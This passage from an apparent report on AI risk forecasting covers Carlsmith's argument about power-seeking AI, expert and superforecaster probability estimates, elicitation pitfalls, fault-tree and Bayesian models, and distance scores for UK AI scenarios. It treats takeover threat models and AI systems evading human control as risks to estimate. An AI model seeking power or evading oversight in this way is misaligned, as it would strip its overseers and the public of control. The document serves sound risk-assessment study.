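| 6. This loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
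| Product | 5% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith's reasons for the fourth figure show how it depends on the earlier premises. He expected smaller failures to serve as warnings, and companies and governments to have strong reasons to avoid damage on that scale. But the second and third premises describe a world in which dangerous systems are tempting to deploy, and he judged that in such a world the probability "goes up a lot". He expected some developers to be less cautious than others, and he was pessimistic about international coordination. On the fifth premise, he noted that $1 trillion in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and far short of humans losing control. Governments might still respond with recalls or bans, but a world that had already let so much go wrong might not recover in time.

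He treated the 5% as a lower bound, even for catastrophes from power-seeking AI alone, because such a catastrophe could still happen if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong commercial incentive. He thought these other routes might add a percentage point or two. He also called his figures unstable, and his low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%.

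In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Expecting APS systems sooner could not explain the whole increase. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts of AGI have moved substantially earlier over the past five years, which would raise the probability of the first premise. But even if that probability were 100% and the other five were unchanged, the product would be only 7.9%. To get above 10%, Carlsmith must also have raised the probabilities of some later premises or given more weight to other routes.

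Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise, in which the superforecasters first answered alone, then discussed the questions on a shared platform and updated their answers. They were more worried than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% on their figures and 21% on his. They were much less worried about the last three, whose probabilities multiply to 0.5% on their medians and about 25% on his. The fifth premise contributes most to this gap, so the main disagreement is over whether people would regain control after a disaster costing a trillion dollars. The sixth is partly an ethical question about how bad a future run by AI systems would be, and forecasting skill may not help much with it.

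When asked about all six premises together, the superforecasters gave a median of 1%, higher than the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their medians for each premise. A group's median for a whole pathway can differ from the product of its medians for each step. For example, if three forecasters judge two steps and answer (90%, 20%), (20%, 90%) and (20%, 20%), the median for each step is 20%, which gives a product of 4%. But the forecasters' own products are 18%, 18% and 4%, with a median of 18%. To calculate a group's pathway probability, analysts should multiply each forecaster's answers together before taking the median.

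Carlsmith moved his estimate only slightly towards the superforecasters'. Their written arguments had not persuaded him, and he questioned how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to forecasts about 2070. Other reviewers thought his estimate was too low. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reduced the argument to three premises and gave them probabilities of 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. He thought it was survival that required many separate things to go right.

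### When detail makes a story more convincing

Estimating a probability for each step of a pathway protects against an error that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman demonstrated in a 1983 paper. In July 1982, they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, many of whom had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations. Both groups used the same nine-point scale, from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

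The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. The forecasters had rated the two events together as more than three times as likely as the suspension, which cannot be right because every future that contains both events contains the suspension. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy. They found a smaller effect when they asked the forecasters about a 30% fall in American oil consumption. The average estimate was 0.22% for the fall and 0.36% for the fall together with a dramatic rise in oil prices.

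Their explanation is that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together. An invasion of Poland would make a diplomatic break quite likely, so people overestimate the chance of both happening, even though the invasion itself is improbable. Each step in a well-made AI pathway causes the next, so readers are prone to overestimate the pathway's probability in the same way.

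Each forecaster saw only one version, so no individual gave contradictory answers. Those who read about Poland may also have gained an idea that the others lacked, and a sensible person might raise her estimate on learning of a plausible route to a diplomatic break. On this reading, the first group failed to imagine that route, but neither group made a logical error. But scenario readers are in much the same position, since they usually see one story and seldom compare it with the outcome alone.

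Tversky and Kahneman also found ways to reduce the error. They asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students gave a higher figure for the second group. That share fell to 25% when students instead estimated how many of 100 men were in each group, and to 11% when they also had to estimate how many of the 100 were over 55. Asking estimators to count versions of the future out of 1,000, step by step, applies both remedies to a pathway.

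### When too many steps make an event look unlikely

Splitting a story into steps can also produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, uses the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for dividing an event into many stages, giving each a probability that is too low given the others, and multiplying them. This happens partly because people hesitate to assign very high probabilities. Ten steps at 0.9 each give 35%, while ten at 0.99 give 90%, and few people have a clear sense of which figure a step deserves.

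Yudkowsky's best-known example is the statistician Nate Silver's August 2015 estimate that Donald Trump had a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. HotAir's *Donald Trump's six stages of doom* (2015) reproduces Silver's explanation that Trump had a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages of the contest. Multiplying those six probabilities gives about 1.6%. Trump won the nomination in 2016.

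The calculation is weak because it assumes that the later stages would be as hard as the first. A candidate who has survived several stages has shown that his voters are loyal and that his rivals cannot easily stop him, so his chance of surviving the next should be higher. With invented probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95, the product is about 14%. This happens to be close to Silver's own correction. In a May 2016 essay quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he wrote that 2% or 5% had been too low and that 10% or 15% would have been appropriate.

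A single upset does not prove that 2% was wrong, because events with a 2% chance do happen. Silver's estimate also had problems besides the multiplication. Morris (2016), in *The One Huuuuuge Thing Donald Trump Taught Nate Silver About Big Data*, reports that the early figures were "subjective odds" expressed as percentages, with no statistical model behind them. Wang (2016), in *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened*, argues that the data had pointed clearly to Trump for a long time and that Silver had gone beyond the data. If so, even a direct estimate, without stages, might have been too low.

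Yudkowsky's other example was a calculation by Jeff Kaufman about cryonics, the practice of freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them later. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, Kaufman replies that he was not a sceptic looking for extra stages. He had wanted cryonics to work, and had set the probability at which he would sign up before he built the model. He defends the method because listing the steps makes a forecaster think each one through and counters the common habit of underestimating how much can go wrong with a plan. Two failures chosen by a critic cannot show how often the method fails. The chain rule is a theorem, so a wrong result must come from the probabilities or the choice of steps.

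### Telling the two errors apart

An analyst can test for the conjunction fallacy as Tversky and Kahneman did, by giving one group the full story and another only the end state. Suppose the first group gives the invented pathway an average probability of 8%, while the second estimates a 5% chance that people lose control by any route. A pathway cannot be more probable than its end state, so at least one figure is wrong. If the first group's probabilities for the individual steps multiply to 2.5%, the persuasive story has probably inflated their 8% estimate. The second group may also have overlooked routes, so the analyst should show them the story and see whether they raise their 5% estimate.

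If the product is far below a direct estimate of the same pathway, the analyst should question the step probabilities as well as the direct estimate. She can merge neighbouring steps and ask the estimator for the probability of the merged step. In the invented pathway, the third and fourth steps have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, so the probability of both, given the first two, should be 0.2. If the estimator gives 0.5 when asked about the pair directly, the pathway probability rises from 2.5% to 0.42 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 6.3%.

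Carlsmith warns that merging steps can hide how many things have to go right, so the merged figure is not automatically the better one. To choose between the figures, the estimator can describe worlds in which the third step happens and the fourth does not. In these worlds, operators have missed most of the agents' serious errors for a year, but no government review rejects a return to human operation because of its cost. If she can think of several likely ways for this to happen, such as the government never holding a review or finding the return affordable, her 0.4 is reasonable and the merged 0.5 was too high. If all her examples are far-fetched, she has probably judged the fourth step without really imagining that the third had happened.

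Even if the step probabilities are all sound, their product can be mislabeled as the chance of the end state when it is only the chance of one pathway to it. Before quoting it that way, the analyst should check, for each step, whether the end state could happen without it. In the invented pathway, the end state could happen without the developers weakening the safety test, since operators might hand over the grid to agents that had passed every test.

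Carlsmith ran two checks of this kind on his own argument. He reduced it to three premises, with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and still got about 5%. He also calculated the probability of avoiding this catastrophe by adding the probabilities of three mutually exclusive outcomes: APS systems never become feasible, they become feasible but safe ones are not much harder to build, or safe ones are much harder to build but no catastrophe follows. The sum is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.8, or about 95%, which matches the original 5% chance of catastrophe. The agreement is weak evidence, because he deliberately kept his answers consistent and, as he admits, had grown used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Asking estimators who had never seen the six-premise version would be a better test.

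## Obtaining the probabilities and their ranges

The chain rule combines the probabilities of a pathway's steps, but the analyst has to get those probabilities from another source. Nobody has decades of data on AI agents running power grids, so to estimate the probability that "operators miss more than half of the agents' serious errors", she has to ask people. The result can depend on whom she asks, how she words the question and how she combines the answers.

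### Choosing the experts

The analyst can let experts answer only the questions they know about. A grid engineer, for example, can judge whether a company would keep enough trained staff to run the network by hand, but may know little about the rivalry between AI developers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to survey 272 experts from 37 countries on 24 kinds of AI risk. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications. They rated only the risks they said they knew, so between 34 and 163 people judged each one.

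Saeri and colleagues preferred specialists to people with good forecasting records because distinguishing 24 technical risks takes knowledge that general forecasters lack. They concede that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues, and perhaps most worried about the risk they study. They also cite research in which specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters did.

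Neither superforecasters nor specialists have a clear advantage so far. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament on existential risks and later checked 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than educated members of the public. But superforecasters and specialists both underestimated AI progress, so mixing their forecasts would not have removed that error.

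### Wording the question

In an FRI survey published in 2023, the wording of a question about human extinction by 2100 changed the median answer by a factor of 750,000. The median was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, and 1 in 15 million when they gave odds of one in some number and saw examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) cites this result in a critique of a later FRI project. An analyst can check for such effects by giving each format to half of her panel.

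The later project, LEAP, regularly surveys AI scientists, industry staff, policy researchers, economists and forecasters. In its first survey, in the summer of 2025, panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, while in the rapid one it writes prize-worthy novels and outperforms any human software engineer. FRI then asked what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid and 28% for slow, which leaves 49% for moderate.

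The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the pseudonymous writer titotal, showed why a share of votes is not a chance. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share she expects is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. FRI scores answers by the square of the error, which makes this average her best answer, even though she believes the chance is 23%. If FRI scored by the plain size of the error, her best answer would be 20%, the more likely of the two shares.

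FRI corrected its wording after this criticism, but nobody knows which question the panelists thought they were answering. One of them, a superforecaster, admitted he had misread the question. FRI asked about votes because anyone can count them, even if people still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. titotal suggests asking for the probability directly and adding separate questions about the vote. The vote is hardly necessary for a pathway whose steps have thresholds and dates, because an outsider can check each step.

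*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a separate Forecasting Research Institute study that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, gives more recent figures. In it, 69 economists gave on average a 47% probability that the moderate scenario would be the closest match in 2030 and 14% that the rapid one would, leaving 39% for the slow one. The combined probability of the moderate and rapid scenarios was 61% among economists, 62% among AI experts, 55% among superforecasters and 59% among the public.

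These figures are probabilities of being the closest match, so they are much larger than the probability that any of the stories comes true as written. LEAP's slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher and AI that can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. If AI stalled completely in 2027, the slow scenario would still be the closest match. Bouchard objects that making the slowest scenario this ambitious may pull all the answers upwards. Connacher Murphy, one of the LEAP report's authors, replied that panelists could understand that "best matching" covered slower worlds too, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already arrived. Measuring the effect would require a second version of the question with a less ambitious slowest scenario.

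The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since used the scenarios as conditions in a survey of LEAP panelists. In May and June 2026, it asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's answers for the period to 2050 as 1% if progress by 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. The answers for slow and rapid progress, weighted by the economists' probabilities for those scenarios, contribute 0.39 × 1% + 0.14 × 5%, or 1.1%, to an overall probability. If the answer for moderate progress is between 1% and 5%, the total is between 1.6% and 3.4%. Doubling the probability of rapid progress at the expense of slow progress would add only about 0.6 percentage points, so the missing answer for moderate progress matters more here. The calculation is only an illustration, since it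 combines the answers of two different groups.

### Ranges, reasons and second rounds

People who state a best guess first tend to stay close to it when they then give a range, so an analyst should ask for the range first. In the fourth step of the invented pathway, a government review rejects a return to human operation because of its cost. The analyst asks the grid engineer what would make the return affordable, and how low the probability of rejection could reasonably be. The engineer says 0.2. The analyst then asks about the opposite case, and the engineer says 0.6 before giving her best guess, 0.4. The analyst also has to define the range, for example as the limits that the engineer is 90% sure would still contain her estimate after another month of research.

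The range for a quantity such as economic growth can be wide even when experts take the scenario as given. The economists in the Forecasting Research Institute study predicted annual US growth of 3.5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, but their 80% intervals ran from 1% to 7%.

Scenario exercises can also make every alternative seem more likely. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock reported that experts who worked through scenarios for several possible futures could give mutually exclusive alternatives probabilities that added up to more than one. Each story supplies reasons to believe it, and nothing in the exercise makes the experts lower the probabilities of the others. Suppose an expert reads four mutually exclusive stories that together cover every possibility, and gives them 50%, 40%, 30% and 20%, a total of 140%. Dividing each figure by 1.4 gives about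 36%, 29%, 21% and 14%, which add up to 100%, but a story that gained more than its share from vivid writing keeps its advantage. It is better to show the expert the total and ask her which figures to reduce, or to give her 100 points to distribute from the start.

The experts then explain their figures to one another and answer again. In the Delphi method, they do this anonymously so that nobody defers to a famous colleague. Saeri and colleagues ran three rounds, in September, October and November 2025. Before the second and third, each participant saw the distribution of the others' ratings and their anonymous reasons, and could then revise her own ratings. Of the 272 participants, 214 completed every round.

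Written reasons also expose faulty questions. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, but the severity scale covered only harm to people and their institutions. The comments showed that experts had interpreted the question differently, so the researchers left this risk out of their main charts. From the ratings alone, readers might have concluded that the experts thought the risk was small. If answers converge in later rounds, however, this does not show that they have become more accurate. The experts may have corrected misunderstandings or merely moved towards the majority.

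The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) repeats some of its questions months later, when events may have changed people's minds. In summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, LEAP panelists estimated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale, where electricity is level 8 and agriculture level 9. FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts who answered both times, and from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters. The scale is ordinal, so these averages are only a rough guide. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their first answer.

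The last task is to combine the experts' answers. If nine experts give an event 1% and a tenth gives it 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%, because only the mean reflects how far the tenth expert is from the others. The analyst should choose between the mean and the median before she sees the answers, and should publish the spread either way. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in LEAP's first results, disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the total variation in forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty for the other half, so even an honest range from one expert would leave out the disagreement.

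### What the 272 experts estimated

For each risk, Saeri and colleagues asked each expert to divide 100 percentage points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) that it might cause in the five years to September 2030. Substantial harm meant, for example, up to 99 casualties or losses of $1 million to $100 million. Severe harm went up to a million deaths or $10 billion in losses. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a comparable harm that can't be priced, such as the worldwide collapse of democracy.

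The experts did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the risks that the experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
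| AI systems with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm. With them, five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, concentration of power, and inequality and unemployment. No risk fell below 5%. The researchers described the mitigations briefly, so experts may have imagined quite different policies. The risks that started highest had the most room to fall, so a large drop doesn't necessarily mean that a risk is easy to reduce.

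These figures are high partly because the definition of catastrophe covers both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion, which are very different events. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that victims of cyber-enabled crime reported nearly $21 billion in losses to the FBI in 2025. Five years at that rate would pass $100 billion, though AI is involved in only some of these crimes. An expert who added up losses over the whole period could therefore call the result catastrophic without imagining any single disaster. Saeri and colleagues originally set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it because some risks already caused more damage than that every year. The change left losses between $10 billion and $100 billion without a level of their own.

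LEAP's experts were considerably less worried. Their median probability was 62% that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and they gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031. This is lower than the Delphi panel's figure for dangerous capabilities alone, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million. LEAP asked about a single event and left out harms such as the loss of democracy, which may explain some of the gap, and the choice of experts may explain the rest.

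Adding the 24 figures does not give the chance of a catastrophe from any source. Eighteen risks at 10% each would sum to 180%. If they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. If all the risks overlapped as much as possible, it could be as low as 21.5%, the highest of the 24 figures. The categories do overlap, since a weapon designed with AI could count as both a dangerous capability and an attack. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability and warn readers against inferring one.

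The confidence interval for dangerous capabilities runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It shows how far the average might move with a different set of similar experts. It does not cover errors that the experts share, and it is much narrower than the spread of their opinions. The experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophe, so the mean can be above 10% even if many of them answered well below that.

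### Turning a narrative into a model

When an expert gives only a single figure for a step, others have little reasoning to challenge. Touzet and colleagues, most of them at the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, recommend adapting fault trees, event trees and Bayesian networks, three safety engineering methods that break an estimate into parts. Step 3 of the invented pathway, in which operators miss more than half of the agents' serious errors, can show how each method works.

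A fault tree starts from the failure and works back to its causes. Operators miss most errors if the automatic monitoring fails to flag them and the staff fail to catch them. The staff fail if there are too few trained people, or if those people trust the agents' own reports. Suppose estimators give monitoring failure a probability of 0.7, a shortage of staff 0.4 and misplaced trust 0.5. If the two staff problems are independent, the chance that neither occurs is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the staff fail with probability 0.7. The probability that both monitoring and staff fail is then 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, close to the 0.5 in the original pathway. Anyone who disagrees with the result can say which of the causes they would change.

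An event tree starts at the first step and branches at each step according to whether it happens. The invented pathway is one route through such a tree. It breaks off at the first step with probability 30%, at the second with 28%, at the third with 21%, at the fourth with 12.6% and at the fifth with 5.9%. The remaining 2.5% is the probability that the whole pathway happens. Drawing the tree prompts the analyst to consider what happens on the other routes. In the 21% of futures where agents run the grid and operators notice their errors, for example, the government might withdraw the agents, or people might lose control in some other way.

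The fault tree treated failures of monitoring and staff as independent, but a company that is cutting costs may neglect both. A Bayesian network can include this common cause. It consists of events joined by arrows, with a table for each event that gives its probability for every combination of its direct causes. Suppose there is a 0.5 probability that the company is cutting costs. Monitoring and staff each fail with probability 0.9 if it is cutting costs and 0.5 otherwise, so each still fails with probability 0.7 overall. The probability that both fail is now 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.53, slightly more than the 0.49 obtained by assuming independence.

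The network can also take in new evidence. If an inspector finds that the monitoring has failed, the probability that the company is cutting costs rises from 0.5 to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.7 = 0.64. The probability that the staff fail also rises, from 0.70 to 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5 = 0.76, although the inspector has learned nothing directly about the staff.

Tests of AI systems can inform some of these figures. Touzet and colleagues argue that a score for what a system can do is an input to a risk model, not its result. A test of how well agents run a simulated grid would help estimate the probability of step 2, because operators are more likely to hand over a grid to agents that perform well. It would not help estimate whether the company will keep its trained staff. Even for step 2, someone has to judge how much a good score raises the probability of a handover. Touzet and colleagues list this link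 between laboratory tests and real-world risk among the unsolved problems.

### Bands instead of single figures

Probabilistic risk assessment, which became prominent during the Apollo space programme, uses such models to estimate how often a complex system will fail and how bad the results will be. In a nuclear plant, engineers trace the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and calculate the probability of each. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) explains why this is harder for AI. Engineers can combine the known failure rates of a power network's generators and transformers, but a modern AI system does not divide into parts with known failure rates. It may also fail in ways its designers never considered.

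For risks without a historical record, Wisakanto and colleagues therefore ask assessors to choose broad bands for likelihood and severity, for example one per order of magnitude, and to write down their evidence and assumptions. An assessor who can't choose between 2% and 4% can still say "between 1% and 10%". The bands are less suitable for the steps of a pathway. All five steps in the invented pathway have probabilities above 10%, so they fall in the band from 10% to 100%. Multiplying five such bands gives anything from 0.001% to 100%. An analyst should use more precise figures for the steps and reserve the broad bands for rare events and the final result.

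Governments also use bands. Touzet and colleagues cite the UK's National Risk Register, which places threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks on a grid of likelihood against impact. A single position on such a grid can't show that a risk might turn out either mild or disastrous. The Delphi panel's method can, because it lets an expert put 70 points on substantial harm, 20 on severe and 10 on catastrophic. If she had to pick one level, she would choose "substantial", and the record would omit the 10% chance of catastrophe.

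### Carrying the ranges through the pathway

Suppose the elicitation gives every step of the invented pathway a range of 0.2 on either side of its best guess.

| Estimates used | Calculation | Pathway probability |
|---|---|---|
| All low | 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 | 0.12% |
| Best guesses | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 2.5% |
| All high | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 15% |

The highest result is 126 times the lowest, though no single step varies by more than a factor of five. Results near these extremes are more likely if the errors in the five estimates are connected. If every value within a step's range is equally likely to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that all five right values lie in the top quarter of their ranges is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand. The chance rises to one in four if a single mistake instead shifts every estimate by the same fraction of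 its range.

Independent errors leave the mean at 2.5%, and shared errors raise it to about 4.2%. The same effect appears with just two steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 0.3 or 0.7. If the errors are independent, the four equally likely products are 0.09, 0.21, 0.21 and 0.49, and their mean is 0.25, the same as 0.5 × 0.5. If the errors are shared, both steps are low or both are high, so the product is either 0.09 or 0.49 and the mean is 0.29. The mean rises because the product gains more when both steps are high than it loses when both are low.

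For the full pathway, the shared error e can lie anywhere between −0.2 and 0.2. Multiplying out (0.7 + e)(0.6 + e)(0.5 + e)(0.4 + e)(0.3 + e) gives 0.0252 + 1.175e² + 2.5e⁴, plus terms in e, e³ and e⁵. The odd powers average to zero because each positive error has an equally likely negative one. The average of e² is 0.2²/3, or 0.0133, and the average of e⁴ is 0.2⁴/5, or 0.00032. The mean is therefore 0.0252 + 0.0157 + 0.0008 = 0.0417, or about 4.2%.

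Shared errors also widen the spread, raising the standard deviation from about 1.6 percentage points with independent errors to about 4.2. The median is still 2.5%, because half of the possible errors are negative. But a decision-maker who wants the chance that the pathway happens needs the mean, which is higher because it averages over all the values that the estimator considers possible, including the few large ones.

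Careful conditioning accounts for how one event affects the next, but the estimates can still share errors that come from the estimator. For example, someone who underestimates how far commercial pressure overrides caution will probably set all five figures too low, while someone who misjudges the cost of keeping a trained night shift will mainly get the fourth step wrong. Asking different specialists about different steps makes the errors less correlated, unless the specialists have all learned from the same few reports.

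Most real cases lie between the two extremes. For these, Touzet and colleagues point to Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for each step from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many thousands of times. A function called a copula can specify how strongly the draws for different steps rise and fall together. Analysts have to choose that strength, and they rarely have data to settle it. They can start with the panel's answers. If the experts who gave a high figure for one step also gave high figures for the others, some of their errors are probably shared, and the mean should be closer to 4.2% than to 2.5%.

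## Measuring distance from a desired state

A distance score helps a decision-maker judge how bad a scenario's end state would be by comparing it with a state that somebody wants. A pathway probability of 2.5% or 4% measures only how likely the pathway is. The same scenario gets different distance scores depending on whose desired state the analyst uses, which dimensions they compare, how they grade and weight each one, and which formula they use for the total.

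### Describing the desired state

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026), a guide for British policymakers, recommends backcasting as one of three ways to use scenarios. In backcasting, a team describes the future it wants in 2030 and works back to today, listing the actions and policies that would have to come first. The team then separates what the government controls from what it can only influence.

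Suppose a group wants the people legally in charge of the electricity grid to be able to stop the AI agents that run it in 2036, which they cannot do at the end of the invented pathway. Stopping the agents requires staff who can run the grid by hand. Those staff need regular practice starting by 2031, and the operators will probably pay for it only if a regulator requires them to. The group therefore needs a rule on staffing by about 2030. This reasoning identifies a requirement of the desired state, but does not show that the rule would be enough or that the regulator would adopt it.

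In AI governance, researchers call some plans of this kind theories of victory. Convergence Analysis defines a theory of victory as a description of how humanity averts an existential catastrophe. A threat model, by contrast, describes a catastrophe and how it would come about. Convergence Analysis thinks theories of victory may be more useful than threat models for judging strategies, because it is easier to plan for one outcome than to avoid many, but finds that researchers have published far fewer of them. It proposes that a theory of victory should be plausible, guide action and be sustainable. One published candidate assumes that AI systems turn out to be much easier to control than expected. Convergence Analysis calls this more of a hope than a plan, and points out that it deals only with AI systems that pursue goals of their own, so it would not stop people from misusing AI.

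"Humanity averts an existential catastrophe" is also too coarse for a distance score, because every world that averts one would score zero. The group has to say what else it wants and describe it on dimensions someone can grade.

### The UK government's five scenarios

The Government Office for Science drew up its first set of AI scenarios in 2023 and published it in 2025. It chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. Morphological analysis removed the implausible and incoherent ones and left 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative.

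For the 2026 edition, the office rewrote the scenarios and made job losses a separate uncertainty, because the old set had mixed them up with how widely people use AI. The new set therefore has six axes, each scored from 1 to 5.

| Axis | 1 | 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | AI automates many digital tasks but struggles with long, open-ended ones | AI outperforms experts in nearly all cognitive abilities |
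| Distribution and model access | A few companies and countries monopolise the most advanced AI | Many compete, and everyone can afford the most advanced systems |
| Security | AI systems often evade human control, and misuse is severe and widespread | AI systems act as intended, and misuse is less frequent and severe |
| Adoption | People use AI regularly, but mainly for certain tasks and with little autonomy | AI is present throughout the economy and daily life, with considerable autonomy |
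| Labour displacement | AI mainly assists workers and creates many new roles | AI mainly replaces workers and creates fewer new roles |
| Global cooperation | Rivalry over military AI drives conflict | Rivalry persists, but countries agree on shared standards |

The end points mark the range the office considers plausible for 2030. A capability score of 1 still means AI substantially better than today's, and a security score of 5 still allows some malicious use. A state with the best score on every axis could therefore fall well short of what most people would call ideal.

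The office did not assess how likely each scenario is. It argues that more data or calculation cannot resolve the deep uncertainty about AI, and expects the real future to combine elements of several scenarios. It also assumed that the UK government would not intervene, so that policymakers could test their own policies against each scenario. The report asks readers to consider which scenario is best for the UK or for the objective they are responsible for. It does not set a desired state, so anyone who wants to use its scores to calculate distances has to supply the target.

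### Two formulas

Suppose a group wants the best available score on three of the axes, which means 5 for security, 5 for cooperation and 1 for labour displacement. This target is assumed for the example. For each dimension *i*, let *xᵢ* be the scenario's score, *dᵢ* the desired score and *wᵢ* the weight. The weighted absolute difference is

D = w₁|x₁ − d₁| + w₂|x₂ − d₂| + w₃|x₃ − d₃|,

where the vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts. The weighted Euclidean distance is

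E = √[w₁(x₁ − d₁)² + w₂(x₂ − d₂)² + w₃(x₃ − d₃)²].

The Slow Burn scenario, in which AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms, scores 4 for security, 3 for cooperation and 1 for displacement. Its gaps from the desired state are 1, 2 and 0. With every weight set to 1, the absolute difference is 1 + 2 + 0 = 3 and the Euclidean distance is √(1 + 4 + 0) ≈ 2.24. The table gives the results for all five scenarios.

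| Scenario | Security | Cooperation | Displacement | Absolute difference | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Growth | 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Slow Burn | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2.24 |
| Open Frontier | 2 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 4.69 |
| Transformation Economy | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 5.10 |
| Take-Off | 1 | 1 | 5 | 12 | 6.93 |

When the gaps are added up, Open Frontier, where freely available AI models spread widely and criminals exploit them, ties with Transformation Economy, where AI is mostly safe but puts many people out of work. Open Frontier's gaps are 3, 3 and 2, and Transformation Economy's are 1, 4 and 3, so both total 8. Under the Euclidean formula, Transformation Economy is further from the desired state, because squaring gives extra weight to its gap of 4 on cooperation. Which formula to use depends on whether the group thinks one very large gap is worse than several moderate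 ones.

These scores come from the headings in the scenario narratives, which sometimes differ from the report's written descriptions of its charts. Augmented Growth has a cooperation score of 5 in the heading but about 4 in the chart description, which would double its absolute difference to 2. The chart description for Slow Burn puts security at around 5, cooperation at 2 to 3 and displacement just above 0, which is outside the scale. If we take cooperation as 3 and displacement as 1, Slow Burn also has an absolute difference of 2, and the two nearest scenarios tie.

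The smallest distance in the table also depends on which scenarios the office chose to write. The office added Augmented Growth in 2026 to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Without that scenario, the smallest distance would be 3, though the prospects for AI would be no worse.

### Changing the weights and dimensions

A weight works as an exchange rate. If security has twice the weight of cooperation, the group would give up two points on cooperation to gain one on security. The next table shows the absolute differences for two other sets of weights.

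| Scenario | Equal weights | Security × 2 | Displacement × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented Growth | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Slow Burn | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Transformation Economy | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Take-Off | 12 | 16 | 24 |

Doubling the weight on security breaks the tie and puts Open Frontier further away than Transformation Economy. Quadrupling the weight on displacement instead puts Transformation Economy further away and makes Slow Burn the nearest scenario. With the other weights at 1, Slow Burn is nearer than Augmented Growth when the weight on displacement is above 3. Under the Euclidean formula, that weight must be above 5, so the two formulas rank these scenarios differently at a weight of 4.

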